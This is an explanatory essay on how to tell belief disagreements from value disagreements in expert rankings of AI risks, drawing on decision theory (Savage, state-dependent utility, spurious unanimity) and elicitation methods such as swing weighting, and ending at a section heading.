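# Probability disagreements and value disagreements in rankings of AI risks

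## What goes into a ranking of AI risks

AI risks are the harms that artificial intelligence causes now or might cause later. Screening software rejects job applicants because of their race, and fraudsters clone a relative's voice to ask for money. Terrorists might one day use a capable model to design a pathogen, and some researchers fear that future systems will escape human control. Governments, companies and research funders have limited money and attention, so they ask experts which risks should come first.

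Experts disagree about AI risks, and their rankings alone do not show why. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 other researchers, executives and professionals signed a one-sentence statement. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. People could agree with this ranking for different reasons. One signatory may think extinction fairly likely, while another thinks it very unlikely but so terrible that even a small chance justifies the priority.

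### The components

A catastrophic harm is one that causes mass death or comparable damage. An example would be attackers releasing a pathogen that an AI system helped them design and killing more than a million people by the end of 2030. An everyday harm is one that already occurs often. An example over the same years would be employers' screening software rejecting qualified applicants because of their race or sex. Researchers define "catastrophic" differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, sets the threshold at more than a million deaths, more than USD 100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to things like democratic norms.

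*Likelihood* is the probability a person gives to a defined event by a stated date. An expert can put a number on the pathogen attack because its definition includes a date and a death toll. Some hiring software will almost certainly discriminate, so the probability of that is not very informative. Most of the uncertainty about everyday harms is about their size, so a better question is whether such software will wrongly reject more than, say, a million people by 2030.

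*Severity* is how much harm an event does, in descriptive units such as deaths, money lost or people affected. *Moral weight* is how much a unit of one harm counts against a unit of another, including whether it matters who bears the harm and when. Forecasts can't settle how many unjust job rejections are as bad as one death, whether a rejection is worse when it happens to someone from a group that employers have shut out for generations, or whether a death in 2090 counts as much as a death this year. *Priority* is where a person ranks a risk, all things considered.

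Severity and moral weight are hard to separate in practice, because a survey that covers many kinds of harm needs one scale for all of them. On the five-point scale that Saeri and colleagues used, a million deaths and USD 100 billion in losses mark the same top level. This equates one death with USD 100,000 in losses, which is a moral weight even if a respondent would reject it. The researchers concede that the levels may not match across harms, and that a lasting authoritarian regime, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

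Now suppose that Ana and Ben both rank the pathogen attack above biased hiring. Ana thinks the attack is quite likely within five years, and she weighs deaths against lost jobs much as her neighbours would. Ben thinks it is very unlikely, but he also counts all the people who would never live if civilization failed to recover, so for him even a tiny probability of the attack outweighs everything else. If both saw good evidence that such an attack is nearly impossible, Ana would move hiring up her list, while Ben would hardly change his.

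Chloe and Dev, by contrast, differ only in their values. They give the attack the same probability, expect the same number of deaths from it, and agree on how many applicants the software wrongs. Chloe ranks the risks by expected deaths and puts the pathogen first. Dev thinks a society owes most to the people it is already mistreating, and so puts hiring first. The belief share is the part of a gap in priority that disappears when both sides adopt the same probabilities. Chloe and Dev already agree on the probabilities, so their belief share is zero and more forecasting will not resolve their disagreement.

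### The divide between AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety researchers tend to put catastrophe first. Their field studies how to keep AI systems, especially very capable future ones, reliable and under human control. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace the field to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned of human extinction from superhuman AI, and to effective altruism, a movement whose members treat such risks as a long-term moral priority. AI ethics researchers tend to put present harms first, asking who suffers from biased data and who should be legally responsible for it. Roytburg and Miller trace this field to critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies (the social study of how people make and use technology). Much of the work on AI in social science and law also focuses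 on present harms. Both fields took formal shape only from the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026).

The AI ethics and AI safety literatures differ measurably. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers. Terms such as "injustice" and "facial recognition" appeared almost only in the ethics papers, and words for catastrophic risk only in the safety papers. They then had a language model score how far each paper's writers took up the other field's positions. In 95.4% of papers, they barely did. Outright attacks on the other side appeared in 32 papers, and ethics researchers made them over four times as often as safety researchers. The exact split deserves some caution because, when Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, their agreement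 with the model was modest until they read its reasons and changed some of their own scores.

Co-authorship shows a similar pattern. Across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. But by their keyword test, 51% of authors with two or more papers had worked on both camps' topics, so the camps are less separate than the first figure suggests.

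None of this shows how people rank AI risks. A lawyer may spend her career writing about discrimination because it is the subject she knows, yet privately believe that extinction is the bigger risk. The camps also don't correspond neatly to academic disciplines. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that both fields draw on several disciplines, in different proportions. They leave open whether some of the tension comes more from these disciplinary backgrounds than from any clash of values.

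### The pause letter and the reply

The two sides clashed directly in March 2023. In the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March, the signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. They also asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?", alongside questions about propaganda and lost jobs. The first item in the letter's list of supporting research was a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell.

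The four rejected the letter, though they agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media. In the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that "the harms from so-called AI are real and present" and blamed the people and companies that deploy automated systems. They called it dangerous to be distracted by "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" (reproduced in Axbom, 2023). In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

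That same day, the Future of Life Institute answered its critics in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Its staff called present harms such as discrimination "deeply concerning" and wrote, "These are not mutually exclusive challenges." They assumed that AI could match the best humans at almost any task, and sooner than many expected. They conceded, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this", but added that the implications would be profound if they were right.

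"Fantasized" is a judgement about likelihood. Mitchell's remark is about who bears the harm, which is a matter of moral weight. The institute's fallback argument requires only a modest probability if the harm is large enough. Neither side gave a number or explained how its ranking would change if the other were right on the facts, so the exchange could be a dispute about beliefs, values, or both.

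### Rival explanations

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, made an early attempt to explain the divide. He called the factions "futurists" and "presentists", and described them as differing both in their values and about the facts.

On this account, some futurists simply want to build human-level AI. The others care ethically about the long-term future and believe AI could change it radically. Their case rests mainly on the ethical concern. If future lives count as much as present ones and could vastly outnumber them, then transformative AI deserves attention even if it is unlikely and centuries away. Baum finds it ironic that the principle of equality that makes people object to racial bias in criminal sentencing also leads futurists to pass over that bias.

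Baum explains presentists differently, citing a practical temperament, a professional norm of working on real systems, and a fear that researchers will lose respectability if they talk about far-off machines. These are closer to a rule about which claims merit discussion at all than to a probability or a moral weight. Most of his presentists were ordinary AI engineers, and critics of discrimination such as Kate Crawford were only one part of the group, so his description does not apply directly to today's AI ethics researchers. He based it on reading, observation and conversation, and did not ask members of either faction for a probability. He was looking more for projects both factions could support than for the source of their disagreement.

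Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, distinguish normative disagreements from empirical ones. Their distinctions and some later work provide four possible explanations.

The simplest explanation is that the two sides hold different probabilities. People who expect fast or sudden progress in AI will want to prepare for advanced systems now, while those who expect slow progress will think there is time to fix today's problems first. Bender, in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, dismissed some of the feared scenarios as "imaginary". But an argument that seems to be about likelihood may be about something else. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni attacked Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case had never depended on it coming soon.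 Prunkl and Whittlestone read the dispute between Etzioni and Bostrom as a disagreement over how important and how tractable the problem was at that point.

The sides may also have different ideas of what counts as harm. Roytburg and Miller observe that safety researchers often attribute a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers attribute it to institutions that perpetuate old inequalities. A scoring model that accurately reproduces past discrimination may be doing just what its builders specified, so safety researchers could easily overlook a harm that is obvious to ethics researchers. The debate over AI companions is another example. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) contrasts the arguments of Eugenia Kuyda, who defends AI companions, with those of the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Huberman does not contest Kuyda's evidence that companions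 reduce loneliness, but he doubts that relief from an artificial partner is the right good to measure.

When people call the divide one of values, they usually mean that the two sides assign different moral weights. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the examples of whether we owe more to people alive now than to people who will live later, and whether the worst off should come first. Somebody who gives priority to the worst off is likely to work on AI and social justice whatever they think about speculative risks. The charge that AI safety is a distraction often rests on such a moral view, but it also includes the factual claim that attention to one risk takes money and talent away from the other.

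Finally, the sides may disagree about what anyone can fix. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and asked how anyone could "productively worry" about it now. Ethics researchers face a similar complaint from some engineers, who doubt that they can translate a call for justice into specific changes to a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. Whether a risk can be fixed is a factual question, separate from its likelihood and severity. Two experts can agree on every component and still produce different lists, because one ranks risks by how bad they are and the other by how much good an extra year of work would do. A survey that doesn't define "priorities" will collect both kinds of ranking.

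Several of these explanations may hold for the same person. In 2026, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh were still asking for a shared vocabulary to separate empirical disputes from value conflicts.

### Delphi studies and superforecasters

Researchers who want to go beyond reading and observation have to question people. One way is a Delphi study, which is a survey in rounds. Experts give ratings and reasons, see the group's anonymous answers, and may then revise their own. Anonymity limits the influence of well-known experts, and the later rounds clear up disagreements that arose only because experts read a definition differently, as Saeri and colleagues explain. If the experts rate only overall concern, though, a Delphi study can show that their ratings moved closer together, but not whether their probabilities or their weights changed.

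A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of unusually accurate short-run predictions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues gave the name to the best performers in forecasting tournaments that began in 2011 with funding from a US intelligence research agency. A domain expert is a specialist in the risk being assessed, and each study has its own rule for who qualifies. The organizers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recruited both kinds of forecaster in 2022. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolved within about a year. Nobody has a comparable record on catastrophes that have never happened, so superforecasters' skill at predicting them has to be inferred.

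## Theory: when beliefs and values can be told apart

### Savage's theorem

Economists have usually preferred to infer people's beliefs from their choices rather than ask for their probabilities, because someone who stakes money on an event shows a belief that she is ready to act on. A ranking of AI risks is also a kind of choice. An expert who ranks the pathogen attack above biased hiring is recommending where to spend the next dollar, and it would be convenient if readers could infer her probabilities and values from that recommendation.

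In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that choices can reveal both, under certain conditions. His theorem is about a person choosing between acts. An act, in Savage's sense, is a list of what the person gets in each state of the world, and a state is one way that things could turn out. Fire insurance is an act: the buyer gets a payout in the states where her house burns down and loses the premium in the others. Savage showed that if a person's preferences between acts obey a short list of consistency rules, she chooses as though she gave each state s a probability p(s), gave each outcome a utility u (a number for how much she wants it), and valued an act f by the sum

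V(f) = Σ p(s) × u(f(s)).

She prefers the act with the higher V. Only one set of probabilities and one set of utilities fit her choices in this way, though the zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

A simplified version uses an urn to measure Ana's probability for the pathogen attack. A researcher offers her a choice between $100 if the attack happens by the end of 2030 and $100 if he draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, 20 of them red. Ana prefers the urn, so he replaces red balls with black ones until she no longer cares which bet she gets. If that happens at seven red balls, her probability is 7%. How much she values money doesn't affect the result, because both bets have the same prize. He can then measure her utilities with gambles at known odds. If she is indifferent between a sure $40 and an even chance of $100 or nothing, then $40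 is worth half as much to her as $100.

Savage used only comparisons between uncertain events, without the urn. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, explains that two of Savage's rules matter most here. The size of the stakes must not change which event a person would rather bet on, and a better prize must stay better whichever event occurs.

The researcher also has to assume that $100 is worth as much to Ana if the attack happens as if it doesn't, which these rules do not guarantee. If money would mean less to her after an attack, she may choose the urn even though she thinks the attack is more likely than a red ball. The researcher will then record a probability for the attack that is too low.

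### When the prize changes in value

Economists call this problem state-dependent utility. Jacques Drèze described it in 1961, and Robert Aumann later raised it in a letter to Savage. Both saw that Savage's probabilities are not unique without the extra assumption, as *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016) recounts. Savage granted that "the problem is serious" and said he would live with it until something better came along.

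*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) adapts an example from Aumann. A neurological disease has left a man paralysed, and he may recover within a year. His wife values extra money more if he recovers, because they can then spend it together. She is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. Buying it would leave her $10,000 poorer if he recovers and $90,000 richer if he doesn't. An observer who assumes that money is worth the same to her either way will conclude that she gives recovery a 90% chance, since 0.9 × 10,000 = 0.1 × 90,000. But if a dollar is worth three times as much to her when he is well, the same indifference implies a 75% chance, and if it is worth nine times as much, 50%.

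Even a complete record of the wife's preferences between bets could not reveal her probabilities if the utility of a prize can depend on the state. If probabilities p and utilities u_s fit her choices, where s is the state, then so does any other set of probabilities q that gives every state a nonzero chance, provided each u_s is multiplied by p(s)/q(s). The product of probability and utility in each state stays the same, so her choices do too.

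This problem can occur without any violation of Savage's rules. Baccelli imagines a surgeon, Mr. Smith, whose wife faces an operation that will either kill or cure her. He thinks the odds are even, but if she died he would enjoy everything half as much. His bets obey all of Savage's rules, and an observer who applies Savage's method will conclude that he thinks she is twice as likely to live as to die.

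In a more extreme version, Mr. Smith would be so devastated by her death that no prize would matter to him, so he would pay nothing for a bet that she will die, however large the payout. Again he breaks none of the rules, and this time the observer concludes that he considers her death impossible.

Bets on human extinction have the same structure, because nobody would remain to collect. Someone who gives extinction by 2050 a 30% chance and someone who gives it no chance would both pay nothing for a ticket worth $1,000 if it happens. Both would also pay $999 at the end of 2050 for a ticket worth $1,000 if humanity survives, since the deal costs them nothing if it doesn't. Prizes for accurate forecasts have the same problem. A loan that the pessimist repays only if the world survives avoids it, but the terms she accepts also depend on how badly she wants money now. Winners could collect after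 a smaller catastrophe, but they might have very different uses for the money.

Decision theorists have proposed several solutions. Savage proposed redescribing the outcomes, so that Mr. Smith chooses between things like "$50 and the operation has succeeded" instead of sums of money. Baccelli objects that the theory then requires preferences about impossible acts, such as one that delivers "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even when the operation fails. Drèze built a theory for people who can influence the event, like an archer betting on his own shot, but most forecasters have almost no influence over whether AI causes a catastrophe. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) disputes the common view that the problem can be solved only when people have such influence.

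*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) introduced hypothetical probabilities. In the simplest method that uses them, a researcher asks Mr. Smith to choose between lotteries over combined outcomes, such as a 30% chance of "$50 and she lives" and a 70% chance of "$80 and she dies". The lottery fixes the chances, so his choices reflect only his utilities, including how they change with her fate. The researcher then divides those utilities out of his real bets to get his probabilities. The 1983 version does not guarantee a single answer, but a different version by Karni and Schmeidler does, according to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (Karni and Mongin, 2000).

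This method relies on what Mr. Smith says he would prefer, because nobody ever really chooses between a world where the operation has a 30% chance of success and one where it has a 60% chance. Baccelli accepts this and argues that any complete solution has to go beyond choices. Even then, the researcher can learn from the hypothetical questions only that the devastated Mr. Smith is indifferent to prizes after his wife's death, not how likely he thinks her death is.

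Tsakas keeps to real bets but adds a second event to bet on. Suppose the paralysed man enters a drug trial in which he is equally likely to get the drug or a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she has no stake in which one he took, so her bets on that question reveal her real probabilities. Say she puts the chance that he took the drug at 60% if he recovers and 40% if he doesn't. These figures average out to the known 50% only if she thinks his overall chance of recovery is 50%. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities, then gives a 40% chance of recovery on the placebo, which is what she believed before she heard about the trial. The method doesn't work for extinction, because it needs some bets to pay out in each state, including the bad one, and nobody could collect a payout after extinction.

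So researchers who want to know how likely an expert thinks extinction is have to ask her. They can't infer it from her career or grants either. For some purposes, they don't need to know it. Baccelli describes theorists who settle for the product of probability and utility, which is enough to predict much of what a person will do. A funder who wants to know how a panel will vote needs only this product, but one who wants to know how the panel would vote after reading new evidence about probabilities also needs to know the panel's current probabilities.

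### Dividing a gap between two experts

Even if experts state their probabilities and values, and everyone takes them at their word, it is not obvious how to divide a gap between two experts into a part due to belief and a part due to value.

If the hiring discrimination in the earlier example is certain, an expert's priority for the pathogen attack is the attack's probability multiplied by a weight. The weight is how many times worse the attack would be than the discrimination, and it combines severity and moral weight. An expert ranks the attack first if the priority is above 1 and hiring first if it is below 1. Expert 1 gives the attack a probability of 0.10 and a weight of 1,000, so her priority is 100. Expert 2 gives it a probability of 0.001 and a weight of 100, so his priority is 0.1. The table shows these priorities and what each expert would conclude with the other's probability.

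| | Probability 0.10 | Probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 1,000 | 100 (Expert 1) | 1 |
| Weight 100 | 10 | 0.1 (Expert 2) |

The disagreement is easy to divide between beliefs and values on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase counts as one step. Expert 1's priority is 1,000 times Expert 2's, which is three steps. Their probabilities differ by a factor of 100, or two steps, and their weights by a factor of 10, or one step. The belief share is therefore two thirds, whichever probability they both adopt.

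On an ordinary linear scale the gap is 100 − 0.1 = 99.9, and the share of it due to beliefs depends on which expert's probability both use. If both use 0.10, Expert 2's priority rises to 10 and the gap shrinks to 90, so the belief share is about 10%. If both use 0.001, Expert 1's priority falls to 1 and the gap shrinks to 0.9, so the belief share is about 99%. The same two figures result if Expert 2 adopts Expert 1's probability and weight one at a time. Changing the probability closes about 10% of the gap if it is done first and about 99% if it is done second. Averaging the two orders gives 54.5%, but neither expert's views provide a reason to use the average.

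The choice of scale depends on what is being compared. The logarithmic scale suits people who care how many times more important one risk is than another, but it can't be used if anyone gives a probability of zero. The linear scale is more natural if priority stands for expected harm, since a funder deciding what to spend cares about the size of the difference. Comparing only which risk comes first gives yet another answer, which depends on the shared probability. With a shared probability of 0.10, both experts put the attack first and the disagreement disappears. With 0.001, Expert 1 is indifferent and Expert 2 still puts hiring first.

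A claim that "two thirds of the disagreement is about beliefs" therefore has no definite meaning until whoever makes it names a scale and, if the scale is linear, says which probability both sides should adopt. On any scale, the belief share is zero if two experts with different priorities give the same probability, and 100% if they give the same weight. Researchers can also report more modest results, such as whether anyone's ranking would flip if they accepted the other side's probability.

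Any disagreement that remains after experts use the same probability isn't necessarily about values, either. Expert 1 might give an attack ten times the weight Expert 2 does because she expects it to kill ten times as many people. The entire gap between them would then come from what they expect to happen.

Differences in probability and weight can also have opposite effects on priority. For example, an Expert 3 might give the attack a probability of 0.0001 and a weight of 10,000, for a priority of 1. Her priority is two steps below Expert 1's because her probability is three steps lower and her weight is one step higher, so the belief share is 150%. A share above 100% means that the experts' difference in values offsets part of their factual disagreement. If Expert 3's weight were 1,000,000 instead, her priority would equal Expert 1's, and their disagreement would not appear in their rankings.

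### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. Ana and Ben's agreement is an example, since they both rank the pathogen attack first but for different reasons. Mongin criticizes the Pareto principle, a basic rule of welfare economics that society should prefer one option to another if everyone does.

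Mongin asks readers to imagine a poor, traditional country considering a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some of its people expect the bridge to bring in so many foreign goods and techniques that their old way of life will disappear, and they welcome this. The rest love that way of life and support the bridge because they expect it to add only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but the two groups disagree about both what will happen and what would be good. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an outsider, such as an international organization, no reason to favour or oppose the bridge, because the reasons behind it conflict.

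Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give a numerical example of a similar case. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling it off, and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each therefore prefers to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is more than five in six. Both men are at least 85% sure of winning, though they can't both be right. Averaging their utilities gives (1 − 5)/2 = −2 whoever dies, so a duel is worse than no duel whatever each man's chance of winning, even though both want to fight.

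Mongin shows that in Savage's theory, if two people assign different probabilities to events and rank at least one pair of outcomes in opposite ways, they agree on how to rank infinitely many pairs of acts, but for opposite reasons.

Expert panels can produce the same result. Gilboa and colleagues cite the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who noted in 1968 that every expert on a panel may prefer one option while the average of their probabilities and utilities favours another. For AI risks, suppose that one expert gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.10 and a weight of 5, and another gives it 0.001 and 500. Multiplying the two numbers gives both experts a priority of 0.5, so both rank the everyday harm first. A committee that averages their answers gets a probability of 0.0505 and a weight of 252.5, for a priority of almost 13, so it ranks the catastrophe first even though neither expert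 does. If it averages on a logarithmic scale instead, it gets 0.01 and 50, so the priority is still 0.5 and the everyday harm stays first.

Gilboa and colleagues propose that society should defer to unanimous preferences only when everyone also agrees on the probabilities. They prove that under this rule, society's probabilities must be a weighted combination of individuals' probabilities, and its utilities a weighted combination of their utilities. Earlier theorists had shown that such a combination is impossible under the unrestricted Pareto principle, which defers to all unanimous preferences, unless one person dictates.

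Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) later proposed a more lenient test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. They argue that tastes can't be wrong, whereas incompatible beliefs suggest that somebody is mistaken. An agreement passes their test if there is a single set of beliefs under which everyone would still prefer the same option. The duel fails because no probability makes both men likely to win. Ana and Ben's agreement passes because they would both still put the attack first if Ben adopted Ana's higher probability. It is spurious in Mongin's sense, but a funder could rely on it as long as Ana's probability is about right.

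Mongin also found that agreement on probabilities alone can mislead. In one example, an urn holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer who saw neither ball asks each of them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Both say odd. Because most of the balls are black, each person assumes that the other drew black, so someone who had drawn black would have expected no white balls and said even. Both must therefore have drawn white, and the observer can be sure that the number is two, which is even, although both people reasonably said odd.

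The mistake disappears once each person hears the other's answer. This is a good argument for the later rounds of a Delphi study, although Mongin suspects that harder cases need many exchanges. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) contains a related criticism of the 2004 rule, which can commit society to a preference that everyone would abandon if they pooled their private information.

### Rudner, Jeffrey and the reporting of probabilities

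Everything so far assumes that an expert can state a probability without mixing in her values. Philosophers of science have argued about this assumption since the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argues that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, and since evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. He argues that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer needs far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had posed the question in that form.

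Suppose two experts both give an AI catastrophe a 5% chance. One thinks that ignoring a real danger would be 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, so it makes sense for her to treat the danger as real at any probability above 1%. The other thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, so his threshold is 50%. She says that AI threatens a catastrophe and he says that it doesn't. They differ only in how they weigh the two mistakes, although they appear to disagree about the facts.

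Baum describes "presentists" who thought talk of far-off machines would damage their field's reputation. People who expect great harm from taking speculative claims seriously will demand more evidence before doing so. When critics call a scenario "imaginary" or "fantasized" without giving a probability, readers can't tell whether the critics think it very unlikely or think it falls short of a threshold they have set for other reasons.

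In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) proposed that scientists should report probabilities and leave others to accept or reject hypotheses. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor deciding whether to inoculate a child needs more confidence in the vaccine than a vet deciding whether to inoculate a pet monkey. If the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, at least one of them may get the wrong advice. Setting the strictest standard for everyone doesn't help, because it is too strict for the monkey. If the scientist reports a single probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each combine it with their own values.

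Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and so must have decided that the evidence for that figure is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, but he still considered Rudner's point one of the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also admitted that there was no satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and that physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws, without probabilities attached.

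Jeffrey was cautious about measuring beliefs, too. He compared betting odds to the mercury in a thermometer, which is a good guide to temperature only within a certain range. Stakes have to be large enough to hold the bettor's interest but small compared with her fortune. Bets on extinction fall far outside those limits, so for AI risks Jeffrey's proposal depends on experts stating their probabilities in words or numbers.

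In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She broadens his assumption about how scientists must communicate their results to cover more than flat acceptance or rejection. She also strengthens his reply about probabilities by distinguishing private from public decisions. An expert can leave her private opinion vague, but people will act on a figure she reports to a minister.

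Jeffrey's proposal still removes the most obvious way for values to influence an expert's answer. An expert who writes "5%" tells readers more about her beliefs than one who writes "a serious threat". But suppose a survey offers the answers "below 1%", "1% to 10%" and "above 10%", and she thinks the evidence supports anything from 0.5% to 5%. She might tick the middle box because she would rather cause a false alarm than miss a real danger, and readers would assume her answer reflected only her beliefs.

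## Elicitation designs that separate likelihood, severity and moral weight

Psychologists, health economists and risk analysts developed ways to ask about facts and values separately long before the current surveys on AI. They call such structured questioning elicitation. They designed their methods for questions about bullets, diseases and school safety, but most parts of a questionnaire on AI risks can come from them.

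### The Denver bullet dispute

In 1974 the Denver police wanted new handgun ammunition. They argued that the usual round-nosed bullet too often left a wounded person able to fire back, and their chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which flattens on impact. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that hollow-points were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets and caused far worse injuries. The proposed *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974) would have banned them. Both sides recruited ballistics experts and argued in public hearings for or against particular bullets.

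In their 1976 study of the dispute over police bullets, the psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman thought that the two sides were confusing what a police bullet should do with what each bullet actually does. Dhami and Mumpower (2018) write in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* that policymakers had ended up acting as unqualified ballistics experts, and ballistics experts as poor policymakers.

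Hammond and Adelman first identified the three things the policymakers cared about in a bullet: stopping effectiveness (the probability that someone hit in the torso could not return fire), the probability of serious injury, and the probability of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each of these. A formula multiplied each rating by a weight for its importance and added up the results. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that the policymakers could not agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones.

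The table shows the calculation with invented scores out of 100, where a higher score is always better.

| Bullet | Stopping | Avoiding serious injury | Sparing bystanders | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-nosed | 40 | 50 | 50 | 47 |
| Hollow-point | 90 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Alternative | 70 | 60 | 60 | 63 |

The alternative bullet is better than the round-nosed one on every criterion, so it is the better choice however people weight the criteria. It is also better than the hollow-point for anyone who gives stopping effectiveness less than 60% of the total weight.

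The real study found a bullet of this kind, which stopped people more effectively than the standard bullet and was less likely to injure them seriously or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the bullet the police had recommended. By Hammond and Adelman's own account, the City Council and all the other parties accepted it, and the police began using it.

This result was possible largely because stopping effectiveness depends mostly on the width of the entry wound, while serious injury and danger to bystanders depend mostly on how far the bullet penetrates. One bullet could therefore improve on the old one in every respect, although the disputants had assumed that a bullet that stops people better must also wound them worse. Dawes adds that all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet when both stopping effectiveness and harm were considered. Any sensible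 set of weights would have picked one of those eight.

The study therefore separated questions of fact from questions of value, but it did not settle the questions of value. Equal weights were a compromise that favored avoiding harm, and a police officer might reasonably have objected to them. The experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost identical, so giving each a third of the weight effectively gave two thirds to avoiding harm and one third to stopping effectiveness.

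The weights in a formula often matter less than people expect. Dawes describes a study in which 80 graduate students predicted the grades of 90 first-year students from ten facts about each, such as test scores and college grades. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. Formulas that counted each fact in the right direction but weighted it at random averaged 0.51, and a formula with equal weights reached 0.60. Two formulas with different weights will rank things similarly if the qualities they add up are unrelated or tend to go together. If one person counts Y twice as much as X and another counts X twice as much as Y, their totals have a correlation of 0.80 when X and Y are unrelated.

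Dawes limits this result to qualities that are not negatively correlated, and a list of AI risks may well break that condition. The pathogen attack scores very high on deaths and low on unfair treatment, and biased hiring does the reverse. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.8, the correlation between the same two people's totals falls from 0.80 to zero. There may also be no option comparable to the Denver bullet, because a funder can't spend the last dollar on both harms. Elicitations about AI risks therefore have to include questions about the weights.

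Adelman later concluded that policymakers should make the value judgements and technical experts the factual ones. An AI researcher who fills in a questionnaire covering both answers the factual questions as an expert but the value questions as a citizen.

### Swing weighting

Asking people how important something is works badly as a way to get weights, because importance depends on how much is at stake. Most people buying a car would call safety very important, but if every car on their shortlist is about equally safe, safety shouldn't affect which one they buy. Swing weighting instead attaches each weight to a stated change, or "swing", from the worst level to the best. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* describes swing weighting as the critical element in comparing options that do well on different things.

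A respondent might read: "If the government does nothing, AI-assisted attacks will kill 1,000 people and hiring software will wrongly reject 10 million. You can reduce one of these numbers to zero. Which do you choose? Give that improvement 100 points. How many points does the other deserve?"

Suppose she gives 100 points to preventing the deaths and 25 to preventing the rejections. Dividing each by the total of 125 gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A policy that prevents half the deaths and a tenth of the rejections then scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. One that prevents a tenth of the deaths and all the rejections scores 0.28. Her points also imply that one death is as bad as 40,000 rejections, since she considers 1,000 deaths four times as bad as 10 million rejections.

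Suppose another version of the question mentions 10 million deaths instead of 1,000. She should then give the deaths far more points relative to the rejections. In practice, people adjust their weights too little when the range changes. If she again answers 100 and 25, her answers imply that one death is only as bad as four rejections. A researcher who saw just one version would badly misread her values.

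A survey that gives no range has the same problem, but nobody can detect it. If experts rate the importance of "misuse of AI" from one to five, one may be imagining a thousand deaths and another the end of civilization. They may give the same rating for very different reasons, or different ratings despite having the same values.

### The person trade-off

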